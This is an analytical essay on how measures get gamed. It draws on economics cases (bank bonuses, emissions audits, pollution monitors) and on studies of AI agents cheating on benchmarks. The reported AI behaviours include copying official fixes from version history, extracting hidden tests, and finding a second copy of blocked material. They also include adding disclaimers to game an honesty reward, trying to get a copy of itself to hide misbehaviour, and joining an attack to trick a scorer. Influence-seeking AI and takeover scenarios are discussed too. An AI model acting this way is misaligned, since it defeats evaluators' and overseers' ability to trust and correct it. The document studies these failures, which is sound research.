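El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that an audience would prefer. Another language model played the 20 characters in the audience. The table shows the results of a training method that also taught the models to predict the audience's reasons. The gain is the percentage of contests that the trained model won against its untrained version, minus 50. The last two columns show how often a language model found misrepresentation in the sales pitches, or disinformation in the other messages.

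| Setting | Model | Gain (points) | Deception before | Deception after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. The largest rise was in disinformation, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. El and Zou describe this as a 188.6 percent increase, which is accurate but sounds worse. In the sixth case, the trained model won more often while spreading less disinformation, so deception wasn't necessary for success.

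The extra deception is too rare to explain most of the gains. It affected about one in 300 of Llama's sales pitches. Even if each of those pitches had turned a certain loss into a win, they would account for only 0.3 points of the 5.9-point gain. By the same reasoning, deception accounts for at most 3.1 points of the 7.5-point gain for Qwen's social media posts. The rest must come from something else, such as clearer writing or flattery that the check didn't count as false. People also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 56 percent of 925 comparisons, so the training didn't merely exploit quirks of the simulated audience. Nobody measured whether customers would have been happier with what they bought.

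El and Zou also report that larger gains usually went with larger increases in harmful behavior. But they compared only three versions of each model, one untrained and two trained by different methods. Neither method was simply a stronger version of the other, so the comparison is not dose-response evidence. The experiment shows that training for success can increase the amount of gaming, but it doesn't show how the gaming share changes as training continues.

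### Older and newer models

Greater capability can raise or lower the share of effort that goes to gaming. In the simplest banker model, that share depends only on how difficult gaming is relative to genuine improvement, and a more capable agent finds both easier. If both become half as difficult, a share of 20 percent stays at 20 percent. If the difficulty of gaming falls by a larger factor, the share rises. If gaming becomes half as difficult and genuine improvement a quarter as difficult, the share drops to 11 percent.

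Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this question early on in agents trained by reinforcement learning. According to the summary in *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), they found across four domains that stronger optimization could raise the proxy reward while lowering performance on the real objective. Pan and colleagues also described abrupt shifts in behavior as agents grew stronger. If such shifts are common, tests of today's agents may give little warning of how the next agents will behave.

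For current models, the most detailed comparison is in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), which examined records of 3,810 runs in which agents had passed a test. Language models judged the runs and counted a violation only when there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut that affected its grade. Two of the researchers checked 39 runs by hand. They agreed with each other on 31, and the language models reached the same verdict on all 31.

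The table shows results for SWE-bench Pro, a test in which agents fix problems in real software. Each figure is the percentage of passed tasks with at least one confirmed violation.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

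Agents mostly cheated by searching the project's version history, which sometimes contained the official fix. Fable 5 did this or something similar on 25 tasks that the older Opus 4.7 had passed without a confirmed violation. If Opus 4.7 could solve those tasks honestly, Fable 5 probably could have too, so the limit on what honest work can achieve doesn't explain all of the rise in cheating.

The latest models passed fewer tasks, partly because an agent that stops cheating may fail instead, but the lower pass rate explains little of the fall in cheating. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, Fable 5 cheated on 67 percent and Fable 5.1 on 11 percent. Differences between runs in access to the version history and the internet are a bigger problem, so Luo and colleagues don't credit the fall to better behavior by the models.

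### A narrow improvement?

Phan and colleagues tested nine current agents on ten kinds of task, most with a planted opportunity to cheat. For example, an agent had to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, while a file on the same computer contained the coordinates. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7.

In software engineering, where cheating meant looking for an existing fix, the results match those of Luo and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra never cheated, and Fable 5.1 cheated on 10 percent of tasks. But Astra cheated in 90 percent of runs in mathematical research and in every run of tedious computation, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 92 percent of the mathematical runs and in all of the office work. The two models seem to have stopped using one well-known shortcut without becoming honest in general. Broader restraint is possible,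 since Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of the ten categories and had cheating rates of 20 percent or less in four others, though it cheated in 62 percent of the mathematical runs.

Phan and colleagues also found that earlier models cheated less on matched tasks, even when they had found an opportunity to cheat. Results were more mixed when Li and colleagues compared nine newer models with their predecessors on the same scenarios. Rule-breaking rose in four product families and fell in five. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases. Grok's rate rose from 40 to 63 percent, and GPT's rose from 6 to 21 percent.

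Other tests suggest that more capable agents game less. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 86 and 89 percent of tasks and never cheated. GPT-4o completed 80 percent and cheated in about 1 percent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest cheating rate, 14 percent.

*SpecBench* (2026) comes closest to measuring a gaming share, because it includes an audit. Agents write software that must pass tests they can see, and researchers then check it with tests the agents never saw. Weak and strong models did almost equally well on the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden scores therefore shrank with capability, though it never reached zero.

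These results conflict less than they seem, because the experiments count different things as gaming. A weak model may write fragile code that passes only the visible tests because it can't do better. That is gaming by the broad definition used here, but not for Luo and colleagues, who looked for deliberate shortcuts. Deliberate shortcuts can take skill. According to *Countdown-Code* (2026), models hacked harder programming problems less often than easier ones, perhaps because the harder problems were also harder to hack. A more capable model may therefore produce less accidental gaming and more deliberate gaming.

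Cheating rates from different tests also can't be combined into a single trend, because the same model's rate varies widely between tests. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs of the performance-target scenarios, but cheated on 24 percent of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 13 percent of tasks in Terminal-Bench, 68 percent in SWE-bench Pro and 86 percent of Ozer and Nti's contradictory tasks. Comparing the older model on one test with the newer model on another could show either a rise or a fall, depending on the tests chosen.

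### When cheating distorts the measure of capability

Gaming can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026), which tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

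In some runs, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer or submitted programs designed to expose the hidden tests. Counting these attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours. The last estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

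Each method makes a different assumption about what the model could have done without cheating. The first understates the model's ability if it cheated on tasks it could have solved, as Fable 5 seems to have done on SWE-bench Pro. The second gives the model credit for work it didn't do. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Other evidence persuaded METR that the model wasn't far ahead of competing models, which makes 270 hours implausible. Plotting gaming against capability requires a measure of capability that gaming doesn't affect, and here the scoring rule alone changes the estimate by a factor of 24.

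Gaming can also have consequences outside the test. METR and Redwood Research found that agents that joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, most often did so to learn how their own test was scored and trick the scorer (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### Why the trend is hard to interpret

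METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same standard software. Better detection makes newer models look worse if researchers don't also apply it to older ones. Changes to the test can also raise or lower the rate. In one study's chess task, the original prompt told agents to beat the best chess programs. When Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to show their ability against other players, cheating fell sharply.

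Fixing a test can reduce cheating without changing the model, but a fix can also fail without anyone noticing. In one task, Luo and colleagues blocked the route an agent had used to reach protected material. Repeating the agent's old commands no longer worked, but in one of seven new attempts the agent found another copy of the material elsewhere on the system.

Developers also change how they train their models. They may train a model to avoid one known shortcut, which would explain a fall in gaming on software engineering tasks alone, or they may train it to be more honest in general. Neither change has much to do with capability, and both can go wrong. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

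Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Phan and colleagues found no sign of this, since agents that said they suspected an honesty test didn't cheat less often. But an agent can suspect a test without saying so.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because it might have learned to hide them. OpenAI's incident reports included cases where the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. According to METR, ruling out such concealment requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which outside testers don't get in an ordinary pre-release evaluation.

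## How strong should an incentive be when the measure can be gamed?

The person or organization that sets an incentive, called the *principal* in economics, can respond to gaming by weakening the incentive or making gaming harder. A weaker incentive also reduces honest effort, so the best incentive usually lies between zero and the strongest available. Making gaming harder lets the principal keep the stakes high, at least until people find another way to game the measure.

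### Where to stop

In the banker model with a ceiling on real effort, true value peaked at stakes of 6. A principal can look for such a peak by estimating how much true value the next small increase in stakes would add. In the version without a ceiling, when stakes are b, one more unit of stakes brings one more useful product and extra damage worth b/32 of a product. The added benefit and damage are equal at b = 32, so the principal should not raise stakes further. At very low stakes the extra damage is tiny, which is why some incentive usually beats none. German birth weights are an exception, because there was nothing to improve.

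This calculation treats the banker's effort as free. In practice the bank must pay him enough to make the job worth his while, including the hours he spends opening useless accounts. Let v be what a useful product is worth to the bank. The banker stops where one more unit of either activity would cost him b in effort. If a slightly larger bonus draws out Δe more real effort and Δm more gaming, the bank gains v·Δe, but the banker's total pay has to cover an extra b(Δe + Δm). The best bonus makes the two equal:

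b = v·Δe/(Δe + Δm).

The bonus per product should equal the value of a useful product times the share of the last gain that is genuine. If a useful product is worth $10 and nobody games, the bank should pay $10 for each one and make its profit by offering a lower base salary. If gaming accounts for 20 percent of the last gain, the bonus should be $8, and if it accounts for 50 percent, $5. If the useless accounts also do the damage assumed earlier, the $8 bonus should fall to $6.40.

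In the "worse mix" school example, learning supplied 4 of the last 10 points, so the larger bonus was worthwhile only if it paid no more per point than about 40 percent of the value of a point of learning.

The general result that a distorted measure should carry a weaker incentive goes back to two strands of work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. A teacher has limited time, so a bonus for scores draws effort away from whatever the test leaves out. To protect the untested parts of teaching, a school may have to keep all incentives weak, even for skills that are easy to test, and in the extreme case a flat salary is best.

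George Baker showed in 1992 that the right strength for an incentive depends on whether the same actions raise both the measure and true value. It isn't enough for the two to usually move together. Prendergast's 1999 survey of research on incentives describes a baseball player who earns a bonus for home runs. Home runs help his team, but the bonus also tempts him to try for one when another play would help more.

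### Giving a score less weight

A college that awards scholarships based on test scores sets the stakes by choosing how much weight to give the scores. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik work out the best weight for a college that only wants to make accurate decisions. As in their earlier model, each pupil adds to her natural score in proportion to her gaming ability and to the strength of the incentive, which here is the weight.

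Suppose natural scores and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally across pupils. Before scores count, they equal natural scores, so a naive college would give them a weight of 1. Pupils then start gaming, which makes scores less informative. If the college keeps re-estimating the weight from new data and adjusting it, it settles at 0.68, where the weight it uses matches its estimate. Frankel and Kartik prove that the college would do better with a lower weight, in this case 0.59.

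The table uses their formulas to compare these weights. The last column shows the average squared error in the college's estimates of natural scores, where 1 is the error from ignoring scores. This column assumes that the college gets the average right.

| Weight on the score | Variation in scores due to gaming | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore scores) | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (best) | 26% | 0.29 |
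| 0.68 (settled) | 32% | 0.32 |
| 1 (naive) | 50% | 1.00 |

The naive college does no better than one that ignores scores. A weight of 0.68 makes the best possible use of the scores the college receives, so lowering it slightly does little harm, and the reduction in gaming outweighs that harm. Cutting the weight by 0.02 adds about 0.002 to the error because the college uses the scores less well, but removes about 0.013 because gaming distorts the scores less.

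The college must commit to the lower weight in advance. Once pupils have taken the test expecting a weight of 0.59, their scores are informative enough to justify 0.74. A college that then switched to 0.74 would judge that year's pupils more accurately, but later pupils would expect a higher weight and game more. Competition makes commitment harder. A bank that deliberately ignores part of what credit scores reveal will lose out to banks that don't, so Frankel and Kartik suggest that improving on the market outcome could require government intervention or collusion.

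Giving scores less weight caps the stakes, as a KL budget does in machine learning, but it doesn't make gaming harder at any given weight. It also helps less as gaming becomes easier. If pupils responded ten times as strongly to the same weight, the best weight would be 0.16, and the error would still be 0.77. The advice to give scores less weight can also reverse if the principal values gaming ability itself, as universities may.

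In Frankel and Kartik's main example, the improvement over the settled weight is modest, reducing the error by about 9 percent. It can be much larger when people with poor natural scores are the best at gaming. The argument is mathematical, though they cite a field experiment by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight that demonstrated the value of a related method.

### Hiding the weights

A principal can also leave people uncertain about what will count. In 1830 Jeremy Bentham recommended that civil service candidates not know which part of a subject their exam would cover, so that they would have to study all of it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines when this works.

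In the model, a worker divides his effort between two tasks. He finds one easier, but his employer doesn't know which, and she wants a reasonable amount of both. If she pays $2 for each hour's output on either task, he neglects the harder one. Suppose she instead tells him that a coin toss will decide which task pays $3 and which pays $1, and that he won't learn the result until he has finished. Ten hours on one task would then earn him either $30 or $10, while five hours on each would earn $20 for certain. A worker who dislikes risk will divide his time more evenly. Rates of $4 and $0 would lead him to divide it more evenly still.

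The average rate is still $2, so randomizing can reduce gaming without lowering the stakes. But the worker bears more risk, and the employer has to pay him for it. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open scheme is better if the worker has no private knowledge of which task suits him, if he hardly minds risk, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balance between the tasks. Secrecy works best when he only slightly prefers one task.

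The evidence for this lever is mostly of gaming under open schemes. *U.S. News* published the weights in its ranking of American law schools. Some schools cut full-time enrollment to raise their median admission scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures. The magazine later said it would disclose less about its methods. Ederer and colleagues don't report what happened to gaming afterwards.

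People can sometimes game measures even when the weights are hidden. Someone who sees the results year after year may work out the weights. A company with hundreds of branches can ignore much of the risk, because good and bad luck average out across branches. Secrecy also does little to deter someone who can fake both measures, since faking both is as safe as working on both.

### Spreading rewards over several levels

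Lenders and schools often set rewards in levels, each with a higher threshold than the last. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, ask whether well-designed levels can get people to improve honestly even when gaming is easier. In their model, people move up when they pass the next threshold and down when they fall below their current one. Part of any real improvement carries over to the next test, but people have to repeat their gaming every time.

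Let C be the cost of a unit of improvement and G the cost of a unit of gaming. Let k be the fraction of a skill that survives until the next test, and d the value today of a dollar at that time. Improving by one unit now saves work worth kC at the next test, or dkC in today's terms. The net cost of improvement is therefore (1 − dk)C, and Huang and colleagues prove that if

(1 − dk)C > G,

nobody ever chooses to improve, whatever the sequence of thresholds.

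They also searched by computer for the best ladder at four combinations of costs, with d and k both set to 0.8. The designer's score combines accurate decisions and people's skill, minus the cost of the rewards.

| Cost of improvement | Cost of gaming | Net cost of improvement | Levels | Reward at top level | Designer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 6 | 9.0 | 630 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.54 | 7 | 15.1 | 630 |
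| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 2 | 4.5 | 629 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 8 | 4.4 | 108 |

The simulated people improved honestly in the first three rows, where gaming costs more than the net cost of improvement. In the last row gaming costs less, and the best ladder the computer could find produced no improvement. The top reward was much smaller in both rows where gaming cost 0.4, which fits the rule that incentives should be weaker when gaming is easy.

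Above the limit, a ladder can lower the gaming share without lowering the rewards if its levels are spaced well. Higher levels often bring better teaching or other advantages that raise people's skills. If a threshold is too low, people can game their way past it and rely on those advantages to improve their skills afterward. If it is too high, maintaining the skill takes more effort than the reward is worth, so they game or give up. Under somewhat stricter conditions on the rewards and the effort gaming takes, the right spacing leads people to reach any level honestly.

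The designer also has to estimate accurately how much skill people retain. In a simulation of the first row, overestimating it by 10 percent reduced the designer's score by 82 percent and led everyone to game the measure, while underestimating it by 10 percent reduced the score by only 0.4 percent. The simulation took people's starting levels from real credit scores but assumed how they would behave, and nobody has yet shown that real borrowers respond this way.

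When gaming is too cheap for any ladder to work, the principal has to make it more expensive.

### Changing who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, which gave auditors a reason to be lenient. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants.

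For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Other plants paid about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

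Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system lowered that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people.

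Plants subjected to the new audits also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut theirs the most. The penalties hadn't changed, so the audits lowered the gaming share without a change in stakes. In the simple banker model, making gaming harder wouldn't increase real effort, because the banker decides on each activity separately. But a plant that only has to meet a limit can either obtain a false report or clean up, so it has more reason to clean up when false reports are harder to obtain.

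Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most, though other evidence suggests that the bonus for accuracy had its own effect. Some false reporting remained. Auditors under the new system reported 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the engineers' checks. Plants knew the date of an audit in advance, so they could run their filters harder that day. They had only two years to learn how to influence auditors they hadn't chosen.

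### Automating the measurement

Chinese city leaders are judged partly on air quality, and their cities used to report their own readings. After 2013 the country built a network of about 1,500 automatic stations in 367 cities. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from just before and after each city's monitoring became automatic. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of airborne particles, immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher.

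The air probably did not become that much dirtier overnight in one city after another. If the automatic readings were right, the old ones had understated pollution by about a quarter. Greenstone and colleagues report that poorer or more polluted cities had hidden more. After automation, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the false readings had left them less protected.

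Automation made false reporting harder without changing what leaders stood to gain from clean air. But local officials still distorted the readings, for example by spraying water near the sensors. In Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and sometimes removed it when the readings became suspiciously low.

In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms. It paid the firms itself and assigned each one cities in several provinces, to make close ties with local officials less likely. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that cities created such ties by hiring their assigned firm for other work. Among pairs of cities and firms that did business with each other at some point, the chance that a city gave its assigned firm a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five firms. The average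 chance in 2015 was 12.5 percent. The increase occurred only in cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted.

After a city signed such a contract, pollution readings from its stations fell, but satellite estimates didn't. Polluters within 15 kilometers of a station also received fewer penalties. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that in cities with these contracts, collusion undid 65 to 130 percent of the reform's improvement.

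Yang (2026), in *Discussion of Strategic Capture of Monitors*, questions whether this proves collusion. The satellite estimates cover an area of about 10 kilometers, so pollution that moved a few kilometers from a station would look the same as tampering. A city might also hire the firm it already deals with because that is convenient. Yet in Linfen in 2018, authorities detained 16 people, including local environmental officials and staff of the monitoring firm, over tampering that had lowered readings by 30 to 50 percent.

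Yang also argues that the reform had some value even if cities captured their monitors, because a city that once altered its readings for free now had to pay for a contract. But the contracts were fairly cheap, so the cost may not have deterred many leaders whose promotion depended on clean air.

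## What follows for organizations run by much stronger optimizers?

A company run by AI systems could search for ways around its auditors far more thoroughly than the Chinese cities that gave their pollution monitors other work. It could also become far better at the work itself. Whether gaming would make up more of its gains depends mainly on whether gaming or real improvement gets easier faster, and nobody has measured that in a working business. Several theoretical arguments imply more gaming, but their assumptions only partly fit real companies. Experiments with groups of AI agents provide evidence both for and against this.

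### Wanting a high score and finding one

Higher stakes make an agent want a high score more, while stronger optimization makes it better at finding ways to get one. The banker model represents this skill through the costs of real effort and gaming, c_e and c_m. Halving both costs has the same effect on the banker's behavior as doubling his bonus. If capability always cut both costs by the same factor, evidence about bonuses would apply directly to more capable agents. But capability, unlike a bonus, can also change the ratio between the two costs.

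A more capable agent may also start gaming at lower stakes, even with the same scruples. In the earlier example, the fixed cost of starting to game kept the banker honest until the stakes reached 4. If greater capability lowers c_m from 4 to 0.25, that threshold drops to 1.

An AI-run company could combine weak stakes with strong optimization. A promised bonus may have no effect if, in Su's terms, it never enters the agents' decision problem. The pressure would instead come from the agents' training and from the owners, who still have money at stake and choose which model to run.

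Much of what happens to an overoptimized model could also happen to a company. Both pursue a proxy, such as a reward model's score or reported earnings, that works best on familiar behavior. Accounting rules, inspection checklists and star ratings work tolerably well because their designers knew how ordinary companies behave. A star rating, for example, is informative as long as a seller can't produce ten thousand believable reviews overnight. Nobody has an equivalent of KL divergence for companies, so a regulator can't measure how far a company has moved from ordinary practice, let alone predict where true value will peak.

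Human organizations also contain people who hold back from gaming, as most losers in the die games did. A large corporate fraud usually needs the help or silence of many employees with different scruples. If a company were staffed by copies of one model, they would all have much the same scruples. The company could then be more honest than any human firm, or it could have nobody who would object to fraud.

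In the overoptimization experiments, the proxy usually stayed fixed during a run, and the optimized model had no rivals. Some simulated businesses also have a fixed objective. In *AutoVend* (2026), an agent runs vending machines for 180 days, and each day's prompt repeats the instruction to maximize net assets. But real boards rewrite bonus plans, legislators rewrite laws, and competitors may expose a company's gaming or copy it.

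### Which gets cheaper faster?

Imagine a gas boiler manufacturer run entirely by AI agents. Investors judge it on reported earnings, regulators on safety audits, and customers on star ratings.

Suppose that as agents become more capable, gaming gets easier faster than improvement does. The agents can then game their measures without forging anything. They try thousands of accounting treatments and keep those that raise reported profits without breaking a rule. They work out the conditions under which inspectors take measurements and tune the boilers for them, as carmakers did with their engines. They also predict which customers are happy and ask only those for a review.

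Now suppose that as agents become more capable, gaming gets easier, but genuine improvement gets easier faster. The agents then have less reason to game. They find waste in the supply chain that no manager had time to look for, design a burner that leaks less in every condition, including during inspections, and diagnose faults before customers notice them.

The table puts made-up numbers on both cases, starting from c_e = 1 and c_m = 4 for every measure.

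| Case | Measure | Improvement cheaper by | Gaming cheaper by | Gaming share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | All three | – | – | 20% |
| Gaming gets cheap faster | Earnings | 2 times | 8 times | 50% |
| | Safety audits | 2 times | 4 times | 33% |
| | Ratings | 2 times | 32 times | 80% |
| Improvement gets cheap faster | Earnings | 8 times | 2 times | 6% |
| | Safety audits | 8 times | 4 times | 11% |
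| | Ratings | 8 times | 6 times | 16% |

The stakes are the same in every row, and weaker rewards wouldn't change any of these shares.

Lower stakes would still limit the damage, if gaming does the harm assumed earlier (m²/4). At stakes of 1, the starting point gives a true value of about 1. In the row with the 80 percent share, real effort doubles, but gaming rises 32-fold and true value falls to −14. The best stakes drop from 32 to one-sixteenth, and the true value they produce drops from 16 to one-sixteenth. In the row with the 6 percent share, the best stakes rise to 64 and true value to 256. Greater capability can therefore make a measure nearly useless even at the best stakes, or make it far more useful.

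In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason to expect the first case. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice can't use trial and error, because no quick signal shows success. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well we can achieve goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and goals that are hard to measure, such as less crime.

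His argument is strongest where the measure responds to gaming and real work in the same way. A search for higher ratings will find flattery, but it will also find better boilers if customers can tell which ones are better. The gap between ratings and actual quality widens most for qualities that nobody can observe quickly, such as whether a boiler will still be safe in 15 years.

Wang and Huang (2026) raise a similar concern with a different argument in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Their agent has a limited budget of effort, which grows with its capability. It can put all its effort into the work, or divert some to making its output harder to evaluate. While the budget is small, the agent gains more from the work. As the budget grows, additional work brings smaller returns, and beyond some threshold the agent gains more by undermining the evaluation. More capability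 could then make the principal worse off, even though the agent's aims haven't changed.

This is a milder version of the ceiling on real effort in the banker model, and Wang and Huang call it a conjecture. They haven't proved in general that the advantage of manipulation behaves as their argument requires, and they assume that the payoff from manipulation grows with capability. A company that kept finding new useful things to do might never reach the threshold. The mixed results from tests of single agents don't settle whether the conjecture is true.

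### A proof of catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) go further and prove that a sufficiently capable agent does very badly under certain conditions. In their model, a designer's true preferences give every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer can't write these preferences down in full, so the agent receives a proxy score instead. The agent learns how the world works, then carries out the plan with the highest expected proxy score. Its objective is *consequentialist*, meaning the score depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

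They define catastrophe using two baselines. One is an agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. A robot like this falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, so the world keeps roughly its present value, V₀. The other agent understands the world perfectly but pursues a random goal. It rearranges everything to suit that goal, and they assume that what remains is usually worth close to zero. A catastrophe is an outcome whose true value is below some threshold V† between V₀ and that near-zero value. If V† is close to V₀, a catastrophe needn't mean extinction, only that people would have been better off without the agent.

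To stay at or above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p)·D(V†, u)

bits of information about the designer's preferences. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, taking the outcome for which that chance is highest. The value of pursuing a random goal, plus half its standard deviation, is u. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that does so with probability u. Roughly speaking, D is the information needed to pick out one acceptable outcome. The designer can't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy needs a long list of fallbacks, and 1/p is roughly the length of that list.

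With V† = 0.5 and u = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. A large company might conceivably supply that much. Marklund and colleagues have in mind terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. Because D grows only with the logarithm of how rare acceptable outcomes are, D could reach terabytes only if they were almost unimaginably rare. The bound also shrinks to zero as V† falls toward u, so it is most informative for thresholds well above u.

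Weaker optimization can do better than stronger optimization, a result called Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts with an equal probability of choosing each plan, as if it knew nothing about them. It then multiplies each plan's probability by e^(λ × proxy score), where λ is the optimization pressure, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose half the plans are mediocre (proxy score 0, true value 0.4), almost half are good (proxy score 1, true value 0.6), and one in a million is bizarre (proxy score 3, true value 0).

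| Optimization pressure λ | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 1.49 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 2.89 | 0.03 |

Mild pressure mostly shifts probability from mediocre plans to good ones, but strong pressure selects bizarre ones. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a proxy with very little information can beat V₀ at some level of pressure, provided that some of the starting plans are better than others. They prove only that such a proxy exists, so a particular company's earnings target might not be one, and the theorem doesn't give a safe level of pressure.

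### Do the conditions fit companies?

The proof assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about the world, which isn't how boards and governments work. Marklund and colleagues recommend continual updating, in which the designer reacts to what the agent does and the agent asks about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open when this would be enough.

Wells Fargo's goals kept rising for years before the bank eased them, and German hospitals were still shifting reported birth weights seven years after the new payments began. If an AI-run company could find in a week the ways to game a measure that took those organizations years to find, revising the measure once a year would be too slow.

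A company also faces rules about its actions, which a purely consequentialist objective leaves out. For example, fraud is illegal even when it is profitable. Such rules remove many of the worst plans, but they work best against tricks that legislators have already imagined. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and is scored on having few outages and good simulation results. It loosens the safety limits that trigger shutdowns and alters the simulator. A regulator can ban both moves once someone has thought of them, but the list of possible moves has no obvious end.

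The assumption that fits organizations worst is that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An owner who objects to forged invoices presumably also objects to forged receipts, and an agent can infer this. Marklund and colleagues extend their proof to groups of outcomes that share the same value. They argue that grouping barely helps if the outcomes in each group are equally hard to attain in the same circumstances. But if one broad group, "solvent, safe and honest", is attainable in nine worlds out of ten, then 1/p is about 1.1, and the bound falls from billions of bits to about 4.

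They could fairly reply that no such group is uniform, because two companies can look equally solvent and safe while one is hiding a defect. The proof is alarming for a company to the extent that whoever writes the objective can't tell harmful conduct from harmless conduct. The proof also requires an agent that knows its world and maximizes without limit, which no current system does. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that today's AI systems, once trained, don't explicitly optimize an objective.

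### Competition for the highest score

A company that declines to game its measures may still lose to one that games them. Suppose 10 of 100 equal-sized companies game their measures and grow 10 percent a year as a result, while the honest ones grow 5 percent. The gaming companies' share of the industry rises from 10 percent to 22 percent after 20 years and 53 percent after 50, even though no company has changed its conduct and nobody has raised the stakes.

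Christiano applies this reasoning to a whole society. Corporations at first serve consumers because that is profitable. As they get better at pursuing profit, he expects them to turn increasingly to manipulation, regulatory capture and theft. People will fix the measures themselves for a while. Eventually the system will become too complex for them to understand, so they will hand the repairs to automated systems, which will optimize some measure of their own. People may be unable to tell when things went wrong, because they really will be getting richer for some time.

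The second half of his essay describes a worse possibility, that trial and error may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well only because doing so wins them more of it. Rewarding systems that seem trustworthy would then reward the appearance of trustworthiness, even in systems that aren't trustworthy. He doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default.

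Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. About 60 percent of American output goes to pay for labor, and workers can strike, quit or refuse to work for a harmful industry. AI workers remove that check, even if no AI system seeks power. Companies that insist on close human oversight become slower and more expensive than their competitors and eventually lose to them. Where markets already reward harmful conduct, AI systems may follow those rewards more effectively than people did.

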